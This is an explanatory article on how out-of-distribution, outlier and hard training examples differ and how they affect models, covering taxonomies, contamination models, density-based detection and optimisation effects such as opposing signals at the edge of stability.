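# Out-of-distribution and outlier training examples: how they differ from hard in-distribution examples and how they affect models

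## What makes a training example an outlier, out-of-distribution or merely hard?

An out-of-distribution (OOD) training example comes from a different source than the cases a model is meant to handle well. An outlier is an example that lies far from the rest of the data by some measure. A hard example is one on which a model has a high loss, or which it learns late or predicts unstably, whatever the cause. Writers on machine learning often use the three terms interchangeably, and a single example can be all three. The distinction matters in practice because an example from a different source is usually worth removing, while it may be useful to collect more examples that are unusual but valid.

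### What training does with an example

Supervised learning begins with a training set, a collection of N pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) in which xᵢ is an input and yᵢ its label. In MNIST, a dataset that turns up throughout this literature, the inputs are small grey images of handwritten digits and the labels run from 0 to 9. The model f gives each possible label a probability, and a loss function ℓ turns that answer into a penalty. The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded label. A probability of 0.99 therefore costs 0.01, one of 0.5 costs 0.69 and one of 0.01 costs 4.6. Training adjusts the model's parameters to bring down the average loss:

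(1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

People want a model to have a low loss on future cases, and the average training loss is only a stand-in for that. Those cases come from the target distribution, P(X, Y), which fixes how likely every combination of input and label is. An example that comes from P is in-distribution, however rare it may be. If all N training pairs came independently from P, then for any fixed model their average loss would approach the expected loss under P as N grew, and lowering one would tend to lower the other. But each pair has the same weight in the average, 1/N, whether or not it came from P.

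Suppose a post office has gathered sixty thousand images of digits to train a machine to read postcodes. Four of them are peculiar. One is a photograph of a cat accidentally labelled 7. Another is an ordinary 7 labelled 1. The third is a 7 in unusual but legitimate handwriting, with a curled foot and a bar across the stem. The fourth is so blurred that it could be a 1 or a 7. A half-trained model will probably have a high loss on all four, and the loss alone isn't enough to tell the reasons apart.

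### Origin, position and response

Calling the cat OOD is a claim about its source, which was a photo album rather than an envelope. An example can be OOD and still look entirely ordinary. Suppose the target distribution is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a second source is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. Every number from the second source is OOD, yet nearly all of them fall in the middle of the target distribution, where its density is highest. Their average log-density under the target is about 0.5 nats higher than that of the target's own draws.

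The word "outlier" describes an example's position, though the best-known definition also brings in its origin. The statistician Hawkins (1980) calls an observation an outlier if it lies so far from the others that one suspects a different mechanism produced it. Statisticians call an observation discordant if it surprises the analyst, and a contaminant if it comes from outside the target population. *The identification of multiple outliers* (Davies and Gather, 1993) defines outliers only by their position relative to the model for the good data, as observations that fall in a stated "outlier region". Under this definition, good data can contain outliers too. For example, if the amount of ink in genuine digits followed a normal distribution, and the region began three standard deviations from the mean on either side, about 0.27% of genuine digits would be outliers, or some 160 in a set of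 sixty thousand.

There is no obvious way to measure how far an image lies from the rest of a dataset, and the choice of measure matters. In *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning*, Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot (2019) computed five measures of how outlying an example is, without defining an outlier in advance. These included the smallest change to an image that flips its predicted class, and how much a prediction moves when the model trains further on held-out data. The five rankings correlated strongly, but the examples they ranked as most outlying were of different kinds. One of the outliers among MNIST's 3s, for example, was a mislabelled 9. Carlini and colleagues also used disagreements between the measures to find a cluster containing every 1 with serifs in the MNIST training set. These 1s are uncommon but valid. All five measures depend on how trained models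 behave, so an image's position on them partly reflects the model's response to it.

Hardness depends only on how a model responds to an example, so an example can be hard even when it lies close to the rest of the data. The image of a 7 with the label 1 resembles thousands of other 7s, and its loss is high only because of the label. Hardness also varies with the model and the stage of training. A large network that trains for long enough can memorise the wrong label, after which its loss on that example is close to zero. OOD examples need not be hard. If the digit set had also contained a thousand cats, all labelled 7, a network would probably learn them quickly, because nothing else in the set looks like a cat. The distinction also matters once a model is in use. *Position: Supervised Classifiers Answer the Wrong Questions for OOD Detection* gives the example of a cat-and-dog classifier,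 which may confidently label an aeroplane as one or the other if the aeroplane happens to have features that separate cats from dogs. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) argues from a safety perspective that OOD inputs and inputs that a model gets wrong are different sets, and that success at detecting the first can give false comfort about the second.

Calling an example "hard" reveals little about why models fail on it, and a good part of the apparent difficulty of the ImageNet-Hard benchmark came from bad labelling. People assembled the benchmark by selecting images that a particular model got wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports an audit in which 32.4% of the images in the half that came from ImageNet had no correct accepted answer. In the rest, both of the audit's judges called 35.6% of the images mislabelled. Images flagged by the audit accounted for between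 42% and 48% of the original errors made by the five most accurate models.

### The taxonomy of Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar

*Dissecting Sample Hardness* (Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar, 2024) makes the most explicit attempt to define the kinds of hard example, because its benchmark of hardness scores needed definitions. It treats a hard example as an ordinary one that has been changed in some way, and describes each kind by how the change affects the distribution. P denotes the distribution of ordinary examples and Q the distribution of hard ones.

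Mislabelling changes an example (x, y) to (x, y*), where y* is a wrong label. The distribution of inputs stays the same, Q(X) = P(X), but the distribution of labels given an input changes, Q(Y | X) ≠ P(Y | X). Three types of label noise differ in how likely each wrong label is. Under uniform noise with k classes, a mislabelled example gets each wrong label with probability 1/(k − 1), so a mislabelled 7 is as likely to be labelled 2 as 1. Under asymmetric noise, the probability pᵢⱼ depends on the true class i and the wrong class j. Under instance-dependent noise, the probability pᵢⱼ(x) also depends on the image x. This is closest to how people make mistakes, since they mislabel a 7 as a 1 more often when its top stroke is short.

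In OOD examples, which Seedat and colleagues call "OoD/Outlier", (x, y) becomes (x*, y). The distribution of inputs changes, so Q(X) ≠ P(X), but the conditional distribution of labels does not. The new inputs also fall outside the support of P(X), roughly the set of inputs that P could produce, so Q(S) = 0 for any region S within that support. For some distance between distributions and some small ε, near OOD means 0 < dist(Q(X), P(X)) ≤ ε, as with noise or pixelation, and far OOD means a distance much greater than ε, as with pictures of cats among digits.

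Atypical examples, the third kind, also have a different input distribution from ordinary examples, but they lie inside the support, in a region to which the target distribution gives small but positive probability. The odd 7 is atypical in this sense, whereas the cat is OOD, with zero probability under the target distribution. Because of this difference, Seedat and colleagues regard OOD examples as likely errors and candidates for filtering, and atypical ones as valid points of which a practitioner may want more.

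A valid example can also be hard without being rare. In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) distinguish rare examples, whose subpopulation has only a handful of members in the dataset, from complex ones, whose subpopulation requires a richer class of models or more data to learn. They acknowledge that their definition of "complex" is not mathematically precise. In the post office's set, hurried 4s and 9s that nearly close at the top might be complex in this sense, and there could be thousands of them.

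### Where the definitions strain

Seedat and colleagues introduce P(X) as the distribution of the whole dataset, including the hard examples. Under that definition, no example could meet the condition for OOD, which requires the example's source to give zero probability to the support of P. The source's own examples are part of that support, so the probability can't be zero. The condition makes sense only if P is the target distribution.

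Even then it is too strict for near OOD. One of their near-OOD constructions adds Gaussian noise to digits. Because Gaussian noise has a positive density everywhere, there is a tiny but nonzero probability that it turns one clean-looking 7 into another, so Q(S) = 0 fails for regions full of ordinary digits. Real scanners also produce speckle, so a target distribution that includes real scans gives noisy digits a nonzero probability. Under the taxonomy, those digits are then atypical and worth collecting. An artificially noisy digit is OOD because a noise generator produced it, and that origin can't be determined from the support of P. It would be better to compare probabilities here, since noisy images of this sort are far more common under Q than under P.

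The construction of atypical examples has the opposite weakness. Seedat and colleagues make them by shifting a digit until part of it is cut off at the edge of the image, or by magnifying it twofold. These alterations are as artificial as added noise. The results count as rare members of the target if the post office's camera ever frames a digit that badly, and as products of another source if it never does.

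The cat raises a different problem. Their far-OOD construction replaces digits with images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and by their formula the old label stays in place. A cat can therefore be labelled 7, yet they claim that P(Y | X) is unchanged. The target distribution never produces cats, so it doesn't define the probability that a cat is a 7. Strictly, the same holds for any input outside the support, including a noisy 7 if it really lay there. However, a human reader can extend the labelling rule to a noisy 7 and get an answer everybody accepts, while there is no rule to extend to a cat.

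Other work on OOD data avoids the problem by separating two cases. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) defines covariate shift as a change in P(X) with P(Y | X) fixed, and semantic shift as the appearance of new labels that do not overlap with the old ones. Under semantic shift, according to *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), the model should make no prediction. A training set usually has no equivalent option, because every image must have one of the ten labels. The cat image is therefore both OOD by origin and mislabeled, whichever digit someone assigns it.

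The blurred digit has no settled place in the taxonomy. If a reader who knew everything about handwriting would still call it a 1 half the time and a 7 half the time, then P(Y | X) is split evenly between the two labels. The best possible prediction gives each label 0.5 and has a loss of 0.69 whichever one is recorded. Neither the source nor the label need be at fault. Studies that try to isolate such images tend to rely on the model's response. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) calls a digit hard if the model misclassifies it consistently (a mean score μ below 0.3, with a spread σ below 0.125) and ambiguous if the score varies more (μ between 0.3 and 0.7, σ above 0.125). The researchers tuned the cut-offs to each dataset so that every category would hold enough images. That is reasonable for an experiment, but a model's score can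 also vary on a digit that people read easily.

### OOD relative to what?

All of these judgements depend on the target task, so the same image can be merely hard for one task and OOD for another. *Out-of-distribution Detection by Cross-class Vicinity Distribution of In-distribution Data* notes that a sample that is OOD for one dataset may be in-distribution for another. When Maini and colleagues merged MNIST and CIFAR-10 into one dataset, the CIFAR-10 photographs, including those of cats, were the complex examples. Seedat and colleagues put CIFAR-10 photographs among MNIST digits and count them as far OOD. Both classifications are correct because recognising cats is part of the first task but not the second.

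Much of the OOD literature uses the training set as its reference and classifies later inputs as OOD if they fall outside it. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), a textbook, counts a dog breed that is missing from the training set as OOD. This convention cannot work for training examples, since all of them are in the training set. It also treats the missing breed as the problem, but if the model's users will show it every breed, that breed belongs to the target distribution and the defect is in the training set.

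The word "outlier" is used inconsistently. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) records a usage in which, for a distribution of cats, a dog is an anomaly, a rare breed such as the LaPerm is an outlier and a new breed is a novelty. An outlier in this sense is a rare but genuine member of the distribution, which Seedat and colleagues contrast with their "OoD/Outlier" class. The review drops the distinction because the methods for detecting all three are essentially the same. That is a fair point about methods, but it doesn't help someone decide which examples to delete. Farquhar and Gal, in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, similarly argue that defining "OOD" as "a different distribution" is too loose, and they divide OOD data into four types (transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions).

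Sometimes nobody has written down what the target distribution includes. RVL-CDIP, a widely used collection of scanned documents, has categories such as letter, budget and resume, but its makers published no definitions of them. Later researchers, with no definitions to check, tested classifiers on receipts and business cards as OOD examples. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) found receipts in the budget category and business cards in the resume category, so some of the supposedly OOD documents were of types the dataset already included.

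OOD is even harder to define for large models that answer questions about images, because their training data cover almost everything and are often secret. In *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) try to separate hard samples from OOD samples for such models. They define hard samples as those from sparse regions of the training distribution, which include blurred or occluded images, classes that overlap, and minority classes. OOD samples show either an object with little connection to the main subject of the picture or an abnormal variant of a familiar object. These definitions nearly reverse the earlier taxonomy when applied to the post office's digits. A blurred digit becomes hard but in-distribution, whereas Seedat and colleagues class pixelated images as near OOD. An odd 7 could count as OOD because it is a variant form.

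Lin and colleagues support the distinction between OOD and hard cases with an experiment on nine models. They took ordinary, OOD and hard cases from COCO, a large set of everyday photographs, and asked each model whether a named object was in the picture. Accuracy was about 19 percentage points lower on average for both the OOD and hard cases than for the ordinary ones, but the two sets affected individual models differently. On hard cases the drop ranged from 6 points for Google's Gemini to 33 for LLaVA-NeXT, an open model, while on OOD cases it ranged from 12 to 28. Models with larger drops on one set tended to have smaller drops on the other, though with only nine models the correlation of −0.65 is suggestive at best. Only 206 of the 5,079 OOD cases, about 4%, were also in the hard set.

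This is good evidence that the two selections differ, but weaker evidence that one of them is OOD. Both selections relied on models' scores. The hard cases were those on which an object detector had low confidence. The OOD cases were those where two image-and-text models, CLIP and BLIP-2, agreed that picture and label matched poorly, and people then checked samples. Requiring two models to agree may by itself produce a set on which other models fail more evenly. All three sets also have the same origin, since every photograph in them comes from COCO. Lin and colleagues argue separately that their OOD cases overlap very little with open models' training data, but the comparison between hard and OOD rests on response, which of the three claims is the weakest evidence of where an example came from.

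## Can one training example reveal which kind it is?

It is rarely possible to tell where a training example came from by looking at it alone. A person can see that the cat doesn't belong among the digits and that the curled 7 might, but only by using outside knowledge of the target distribution, such as what a post office does. The task is much harder for a program that has only the images, and a simple statistical model shows how much harder.

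### A mixture of two sources

The statistician Peter Huber introduced the standard model of a contaminated dataset in 1964. Every observation comes from the mixture

F = (1 − ε)P + εQ

where P is the target distribution, Q is some other source and ε is the share of the data that Q supplies. (Q is narrower here than in the taxonomy of Seedat and colleagues, where it covered every kind of hard example.) *Confidence regions and minimax rates in outlier-robust estimation on the probability simplex* (2019) describes the model as a decision made before each draw, like the toss of a biased coin: with probability 1 − ε the draw comes from P, and otherwise from Q. A record of the tosses would settle every question of origin, but the dataset doesn't include one.

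If p and q are the densities of the two sources, Bayes' rule gives the probability that an example at x came from Q:

εq(x) / [(1 − ε)p(x) + εq(x)]

A strange example has a low p(x), but that makes it more likely to have come from Q only if q(x) isn't just as low. Judging where it came from therefore requires knowing ε and Q as well as P. *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025) points out that ε and the contaminating distribution are both unknown, and that anyone who wants valid inferences has to model them. Not knowing ε is a problem on its own, and *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (2026) links it to the computational difficulty of building reliable confidence sets.

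More data won't help, because data can at best determine F, and the same F can be divided into a target distribution and contamination in many ways. Suppose 99% of the images are ordinary digits and 1% are curled 7s. The target distribution might include 1% curled 7s, with no contamination. Or it might include only ordinary digits, and the curled 7s came from a type designer's sketchbook. Both explanations give the same F, so the split is not identifiable in the statistical sense.

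Even exact knowledge of P doesn't fix ε. Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues (2023), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility*, set out the algebra. For any δ between 0 and 1 − ε,

(1 − ε)P + εQ = (1 − ε − δ)P + (ε + δ)Q′, where Q′ = (εQ + δP)/(ε + δ)

The new source Q′ produces some ordinary digits, and nothing in the data rules that out. F and P determine only an upper limit on the target's share. This limit is the smallest value of f(x)/p(x), where f and p are the densities of F and P. Most methods assume that Q contains no portion of P. Under this condition, called irreducibility, the limit equals the true share. Zhu and colleagues give cases where irreducibility fails, such as using a detector to find gamma rays from caesium-137 against background radiation that covers all the same energies.

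The ambiguity persists even when P is known to be a normal distribution and only its mean is unknown. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) explain in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* that two such distributions with slightly different means can produce identical mixtures if each is mixed with a suitable Q. In one dimension, with a standard deviation of 1 and ε = 5%, the means can be about 0.13 apart, and even an infinite sample wouldn't distinguish them.

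They add that in high dimensions, outliers can shift the mean a good deal even when no single outlier is identifiable. For example, draws from a standard normal distribution in 10,000 dimensions lie about 100 units from the mean, give or take 0.7. If a second source has the same shape but is centered 5 units away, its points lie about 100.1 units from the original mean, well within the usual range. They would stand out along the direction of the shift, but you can't identify that direction from a single example.

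Strong enough assumptions remove the ambiguity. *Parameter recovery in two-component contamination mixtures* (2016) proves that the split between target and contamination is unique if the target's density is known and the contamination is a shifted copy of it. The second assumption fails for stray photographs in a dataset of digits. Even when both assumptions hold, knowing the split gives only a probability that a given point is contamination where the two distributions overlap.

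### A count of lone examples

Suppose a training set has 50,000 examples from the target distribution. Common patterns make up 98% of the target, and the other 2% is spread over 1,000 rare subpopulations, each with a frequency of 1/50,000. The chance that a given rare subpopulation appears exactly once is

50,000 × (1/50,000) × (1 − 1/50,000)^49,999 ≈ 1/e ≈ 0.368

So about 368 of them appear once, 368 don't appear at all, and 264 appear twice or more. If the set also contains 250 unrelated one-off images, such as the cat, a restaurant bill and a thumb over the lens, it has 618 lone examples, and the chance that a randomly chosen one is OOD is 250/618, or about 40%. The unrelated images are only 0.5% of the whole set, but they make up a large share of the lone examples because nearly all the valid examples have others like them.

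No score based on isolation alone can improve on that 40%, because all 618 examples are equally isolated. Deleting all of them removes the strays, but also the only examples of 368 valid subpopulations. The memorisation score measures how much including an example in training raises the chance of predicting its label correctly. It has a similar problem, because a model may be unable to predict either kind of label from the rest of the data. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) looked through examples with high scores and found a mixture of atypical examples, outliers and mislabelled examples.

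The 40% figure depends on assumed numbers that we wouldn't know for a real dataset. With 50 strays it would be 12%, and with 1,000 it would be 73%. The length of the target's tail matters just as much. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, considers 50,000 examples from 50,000 subpopulations that follow Zipf's law, so the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples, or 8,500, are then the only one of their kind. If 250 strays were added to these valid lone examples, a lone example such as the curled 7 would have only a 3% probability of being OOD, though it would look the same in either dataset.

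A statistician might try to estimate the number of strays from the subpopulations that appear more than once. In the first example, about 184 appear twice and 61 three times. If all rare subpopulations are equally frequent, those counts imply about 368 valid lone examples, which leaves 250 strays. But this estimates only the total and doesn't identify which images are strays. The estimate also fails if the target has many far rarer subpopulations, whose members would appear at most once. Feldman calls these "outlier" subpopulations and uses "atypical" for those with a frequency near 1/n in a dataset of n examples. He argues that a single sample can't distinguish the two. Both are in-distribution in the sense used here, though memorising an example from an outlier subpopulation is of little use for future cases.

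### Why density is not a way out

An obvious next step is to fit a probability density to the data and flag the examples where it is lowest. A model fitted to a contaminated dataset learns F rather than P, but suppose that it somehow gave the density of P perfectly. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that the ranking would still depend on how somebody chose to encode the inputs. Density is probability per unit of volume, and a new encoding stretches some regions and squeezes others. If an invertible function g re-encodes x, the density at the new point is

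p(x) / |det ∂g/∂x|

Suppose a single measurement x, such as the darkness of a stroke, lies between 0 and 1 with density 2x. The palest strokes, with x near 0, have the lowest density. Recording x² or x³ instead would keep the same information about every stroke but change the densities. With x², the density is 1 everywhere, so no stroke stands out. With x³, the density is 2/(3x), so the palest strokes have the highest density.

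The same problem arises in higher dimensions. Le Lan and Dinh prove that when a distribution has positive density throughout a convex space, some re-encoding gives every point any chosen density, provided the chosen densities vary continuously and stay above some positive minimum. In two or more dimensions, a re-encoding can even swap the densities of an ordinary point and an outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Mapping the data to a bell curve is therefore not enough to identify outliers by their density.

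They also build an image of 15,625 pixels, nearly all close to black. About one in a thousand is white and one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. (The paper prints the white share as 1001⁻³, but the densities it reports require 1/1001.) The near-black pixels are spread over a thousand times the volume of colour space that the white ones occupy, so both have a density of about 0.001, even though the white pixels look like the anomalies. Only the dark grey pixels have a lower density, at 0.0001.

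Le Lan and Dinh concede that people rarely transform inputs to defeat a detector, but they point out that cameras and image processing already transform inputs in ways nobody chose with anomalies in mind. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) recounts a well-known practical failure, which Nalisnick and colleagues found in 2019. Deep generative models can give OOD datasets a higher likelihood than their training data. Researchers disagree about why. One explanation, which assumes that the two distributions never overlap, is that the density estimates are poor. Le Lan and Dinh doubt that assumption because the slightest Gaussian noise on either dataset would break it. The failure is therefore consistent with their theorem but doesn't confirm it.

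Dividing p(x) by a second density removes the dependence on encoding, because a change of encoding stretches both densities by the same factor, which cancels. But the second density has to describe where anomalies come from, so choosing it means guessing Q. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) shows that this guess matters, deriving different detection features from different assumptions about the OOD distribution.

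### What learning theory allows

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), which extends a 2022 conference paper, examines whether an algorithm could learn to detect OOD inputs without such a guess. Its setting is easier than a contaminated training set, because the learner receives a clean sample from P and has to recognise draws from Q only later. Detection is learnable if a single algorithm's error approaches the best achievable error as the sample grows, at a rate that holds for every pair of P and Q under consideration.

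If P and Q can be any pair of distributions, detection is unlearnable for any non-trivial set of detection rules, because P and Q may produce some of the same inputs. The better verdict on those inputs depends on how common Q is there, and a sample from P contains no information about that. Fang and colleagues also prove that detection is unlearnable for many sets of rules even when P and Q never overlap. Without overlap, detection with ordinary fully connected networks is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition, but there are so many possible images that this is little reassurance.

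*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) relaxes the definition by letting the necessary sample size depend on the particular P and Q. Even then, detection isn't always learnable when P and Q don't overlap, because any finite sample is consistent with infinitely many pairs. This disproves a conjecture from the 2022 paper. Detection becomes learnable if P and Q are separated by more than a known distance τ, in which case the detector can accept an input only if it lies within τ of a training example. It is also learnable if P and Q don't overlap and either has a sufficiently smooth density. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks have such properties.

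The gap rule can't clean the training set, because every training example is at distance zero from itself and the rule therefore accepts them all, including the cat. RBC Borealis' *Out-of-distribution II* therefore treats removing outliers from a single mixed dataset as a separate problem from detecting them with a clean reference set.

### Information that can settle the origin

A trusted reference set is most useful against large groups. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) describes a dataset in which half the points are real and the other half follow the same distribution, shifted far away. The points alone can't show which half is real, but an algorithm could report both possibilities, and a few verified points would decide between them. In general, roughly log m verified points can choose among m candidate answers. However, the chosen answer can be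 no more accurate than the best candidate, and according to *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025), earlier algorithms produced only rough candidates.

Checking lone examples takes a far larger reference set. Suppose the post office had the set of 50,000 and another 1,000 digits that it had verified. A given rare subpopulation has a 2% chance of appearing among those 1,000, so only about seven of the 368 valid lone examples would have a match in the reference set. For lone examples without a match, the chance of being OOD would rise only from 40% to 41%. Covering 95% of the rare subpopulations would take about 150,000 verified digits. A reference set can also be misleading if it comes from one town and the machine will serve the whole country.

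Comparing an example with similar ones in the training set takes less work. This is a good way to find label errors, since if thousands of similar images are labeled 7, one labeled 1 is probably mislabeled. Feldman notes that a lone example can't be checked this way, and its recorded label may be the best guess there is. Having similar examples is good evidence that an example isn't a stray only if strays occur singly. Suppose the 250 strays were instead 50 objects, each photographed five times. Every stray would then belong to a group of five, while only about four of the 1,000 rare subpopulations would have five or more members. A rule that kept groups and deleted lone examples would keep every stray and delete 368 valid digits.

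Provenance records, such as a scanner's serial number or the address of a web page, come closest to recovering Huber's coin tosses, but they don't help when they are missing or too coarse. If someone put the photograph of the cat through the sorting machine, its record would look just like an envelope's. A dataset's name is even coarser, and would not have separated the ordinary, hard and OOD photographs that Lin and colleagues compared.

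An expert who knows what the target includes and what the label should be can often tell which kind an example is by looking. Showing someone 618 images would be quite practical. Partial expertise is useful too. Zhu and colleagues prove that if P is known, reliable judgements in one region can fix the target's share of the whole dataset. Suppose clear 3s make up 10% of the target but 9% of the dataset. If an expert finds that all of them are genuine, the target's share is 0.09/0.10, or 90%. If only nine in ten are genuine throughout that region, it is 81%. This is only a proportion, so the expert still has to judge the other images one by one. A correct label also doesn't prove that an image came from the target. An expert who checks only the label will accept a correctly labelled 7 from a computer font. Two experts may also disagree about the blurred digit.

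## How can a few unusual examples change a whole model?

Adding a single point can change the slope of a fitted line from positive to negative. The points (1,1), (2,2), (3,3) and (4,4) lie exactly on a line of slope 1. Least squares, the usual way to fit a line, picks the line with the smallest sum of squared residuals, which are the vertical gaps between the points and the line. Adding the point (20,0) changes the slope of the least-squares line from 1 to −0.12.

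| Point | Height of the new line | Residual | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 2.60 | −1.60 | 0.300 |
| (2,2) | 2.48 | −0.48 | 0.264 |
| (3,3) | 2.36 | 0.64 | 0.236 |
| (4,4) | 2.24 | 1.76 | 0.216 |
| (20,0) | 0.32 | −0.32 | 0.984 |

The added point caused the whole change, yet it has the smallest residual of the five. Deleting the point with the largest residual would remove (4,4) and give a slope of −0.10.

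Adding (20,20) instead leaves the slope at 1 and makes it far more reliable. If every y-value has independent noise with variance σ², the variance of the slope is σ²/Σ(xᵢ − x̄)², where x̄ is the average x. The sum is 5 for the original points and 250 with a fifth point at x = 20, so the variance falls fifty-fold. The two added points are equally extreme in x, which gives them their influence. Whether it helps depends on whether they agree with the true relation between x and y.

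### Leverage and influence

Statisticians measure the first part, extremity, by leverage:

hᵢ = 1/n + (xᵢ − x̄)² / Σⱼ(xⱼ − x̄)²

A point's leverage, h, is how much the fitted line's height at that point changes when the point's y-value rises by 1. The formula for h doesn't include y, so (20,0) and (20,20) both have a leverage of 0.984. The line will pass close to a point with leverage this high for almost any y-value, so the residual at (20,0) is only −0.32. Dividing that residual by 1 − h gives the error at (20,0) of a line fitted without the point, which is −0.32/0.016 = −20. Memorisation scores also compare training with an example to training without it.

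The influence function, which the statistician Frank Hampel introduced, measures how far an estimate moves when a tiny share of the data is placed at one point. It uses Huber's mixture with all of the contamination at a single point z. If T(F) is the estimate from a distribution F, and δ_z is a distribution with all its probability at z, then

IF(z) = limit as ε → 0 of [T((1 − ε)F + εδ_z) − T(F)] / ε

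For the slope of a least-squares line with intercept a and slope b, this works out as

IF(x, y) = (x − x̄)(y − a − bx) / Var(x)

The first factor is the point's distance from the centre, and the second is its disagreement with the existing line. Neither has a limit, so one point can have an arbitrarily large influence. At (20,20) the second factor is zero and the slope doesn't change. At (20,0) the function equals 17.5 × (−20)/1.25, or −280. Multiplying this by the point's share of the data, one fifth, gives a predicted fall of 56 in the slope, but the actual fall is 1.12. The function describes the effect of a point with a very small share of the data, and a point this extreme also greatly increases the variance of x, which reduces its effect on the slope.

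This arithmetic is the same whether (20,0) is a typing error or a valid case from a region where the true relation bends downwards. In the second case, the straight line is the wrong model, and deleting the point would hide that.

The same idea extends to models with many parameters. Removing an example z from N training examples changes the parameters by roughly (1/N)H⁻¹∇ℓ(z), where ∇ℓ(z) is the gradient of the example's loss and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. This formula assumes that training has reached a minimum where the average loss curves upward in every direction. A neural network in the middle of training hasn't reached one, so it helps to look at how unusual examples change the model from one step to the next.

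### Opposing signals

Gradient descent changes a network's parameters θ in small steps, θ ← θ − η∇L, where L is the average loss and η is the learning rate. The gradient ∇L is the average of the individual examples' gradients, and some of these are much larger than others. In the last layer of a classifier, an example's gradient is (p − y)hᵀ, where p holds the predicted probabilities, y has a one for the recorded label and zeros elsewhere, and h holds the activations that reach the layer. The size of this gradient is the size of the error, p − y, multiplied by the size of the activations, so a few examples with large errors and strong activations can outweigh many others.

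Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023), in *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, found groups of such examples in CIFAR-10, an ordinary image dataset. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, using the whole training set at every step, and picked out the images whose loss changed most in a single step. These images tended to form pairs of groups that shared a strong visual feature but had different labels. In one pair, all the images had a bright blue sky, but one group showed planes and the other showed other things, such as birds.

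Early in training, the network has no features subtle enough to separate birds from planes, but it responds strongly to blue. Moving the parameters towards "sky means plane" lowers the loss on planes with sky and raises it on everything else with sky. The two groups' gradients therefore point in opposite directions. The network soon settles on the floor of a narrow valley in the loss, where these gradients nearly cancel and it predicts "plane" about as often as planes occur among images with sky.

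Training then continues along the valley, and the walls get steeper as the network learns better features. Rosenfeld and Risteski analyse why in a small linear network with output c(b·x + b₀·x₀), where x holds the ordinary features and x₀ is a feature like the sky that appears in only a small fraction p of the examples. They give x₀ a squared length of α/p, so a rarer feature is also a stronger one. The curvature of the average loss in the direction that controls the use of x₀ is then c²α, which does not depend on p. The feature is as often positive as negative but raises the target either way, so the best value of b₀ is zero. However, c also multiplies the ordinary features and grows as the network learns them, so the network becomes more sensitive to a small error in b₀ even while b₀ stays near zero.

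The steps become unstable if the walls get too steep. In a direction with curvature λ, each step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the valley floor by 1 − ηλ. With a learning rate of 0.1, a curvature of 19 gives a factor of −0.9, so the parameters cross the floor at every step but get closer to it. A curvature of 21 gives −1.1, and after twenty steps the distance is nearly seven times as large. The boundary between these two cases is λ = 2/η. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) describes how the largest curvature rises to about 2/η and then hovers there.

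Once the parameters start to bounce between the walls, the network assigns too much probability to "plane" for every image with sky on one step and too little on the next. The losses of the two groups swing in opposite directions by growing amounts. Because the groups are small, the swings barely affect the average loss at first, but they eventually grow large enough to make it spike. Either the network then relies less on the sky, which flattens the valley, or the parameters land in a different valley.

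Rosenfeld and Risteski checked this account by feeding the network a plain block of sky colour during training. Its predictions swung between "plane" and other classes as expected, and its response to the colour first grew and then slowly faded. When they trained another network, VGG-11, with steps too small to cause oscillation, its responses to such features kept growing. The oscillation may therefore be useful by making a network rely less on backgrounds. The researchers found similar pairs in text, where a colon often comes before either "the" or a new line. They only conjecture that opposing signals directly cause the edge of stability.

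These are valid in-distribution examples, although the title of Rosenfeld and Risteski's paper calls them outliers. An image of a bird in front of a blue sky, for instance, belongs in CIFAR-10 and has the right label. Rosenfeld and Risteski do not formally define an outlier or a feature. They sorted the images by eye, showed twenty per group as an arbitrary cut-off, and point out that group membership depends on the network's internal representation and can change during training. They also found opposing groups when a small network was learning a smooth curve from evenly spaced points, where no point is an outlier in the usual sense.

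### Distance is not enough

Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, tested which kinds of unusual examples have this effect. They trained a small network to tell cars from trucks with 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and followed four groups of 50: typical images, images near the boundary between the classes, typical images with flipped labels, and images pushed far from the centre of their class. When training reached the edge of stability, they made two copies of the run and halved the learning rate in one, which moved that copy away from the edge. With squared-error loss, staying at the edge sped up learning on the displaced and mislabelled images and slowed it on the other two groups.

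The displaced images had all moved in one direction, along the line between the two class centres. When Kwag and colleagues instead moved them equally far in random directions at right angles to that line, the images' effect on the steepest direction of the loss fell by a factor of about ten, and most of the trade-off disappeared. Examples can be far from the rest and still have little joint influence if their gradients don't reinforce one another.

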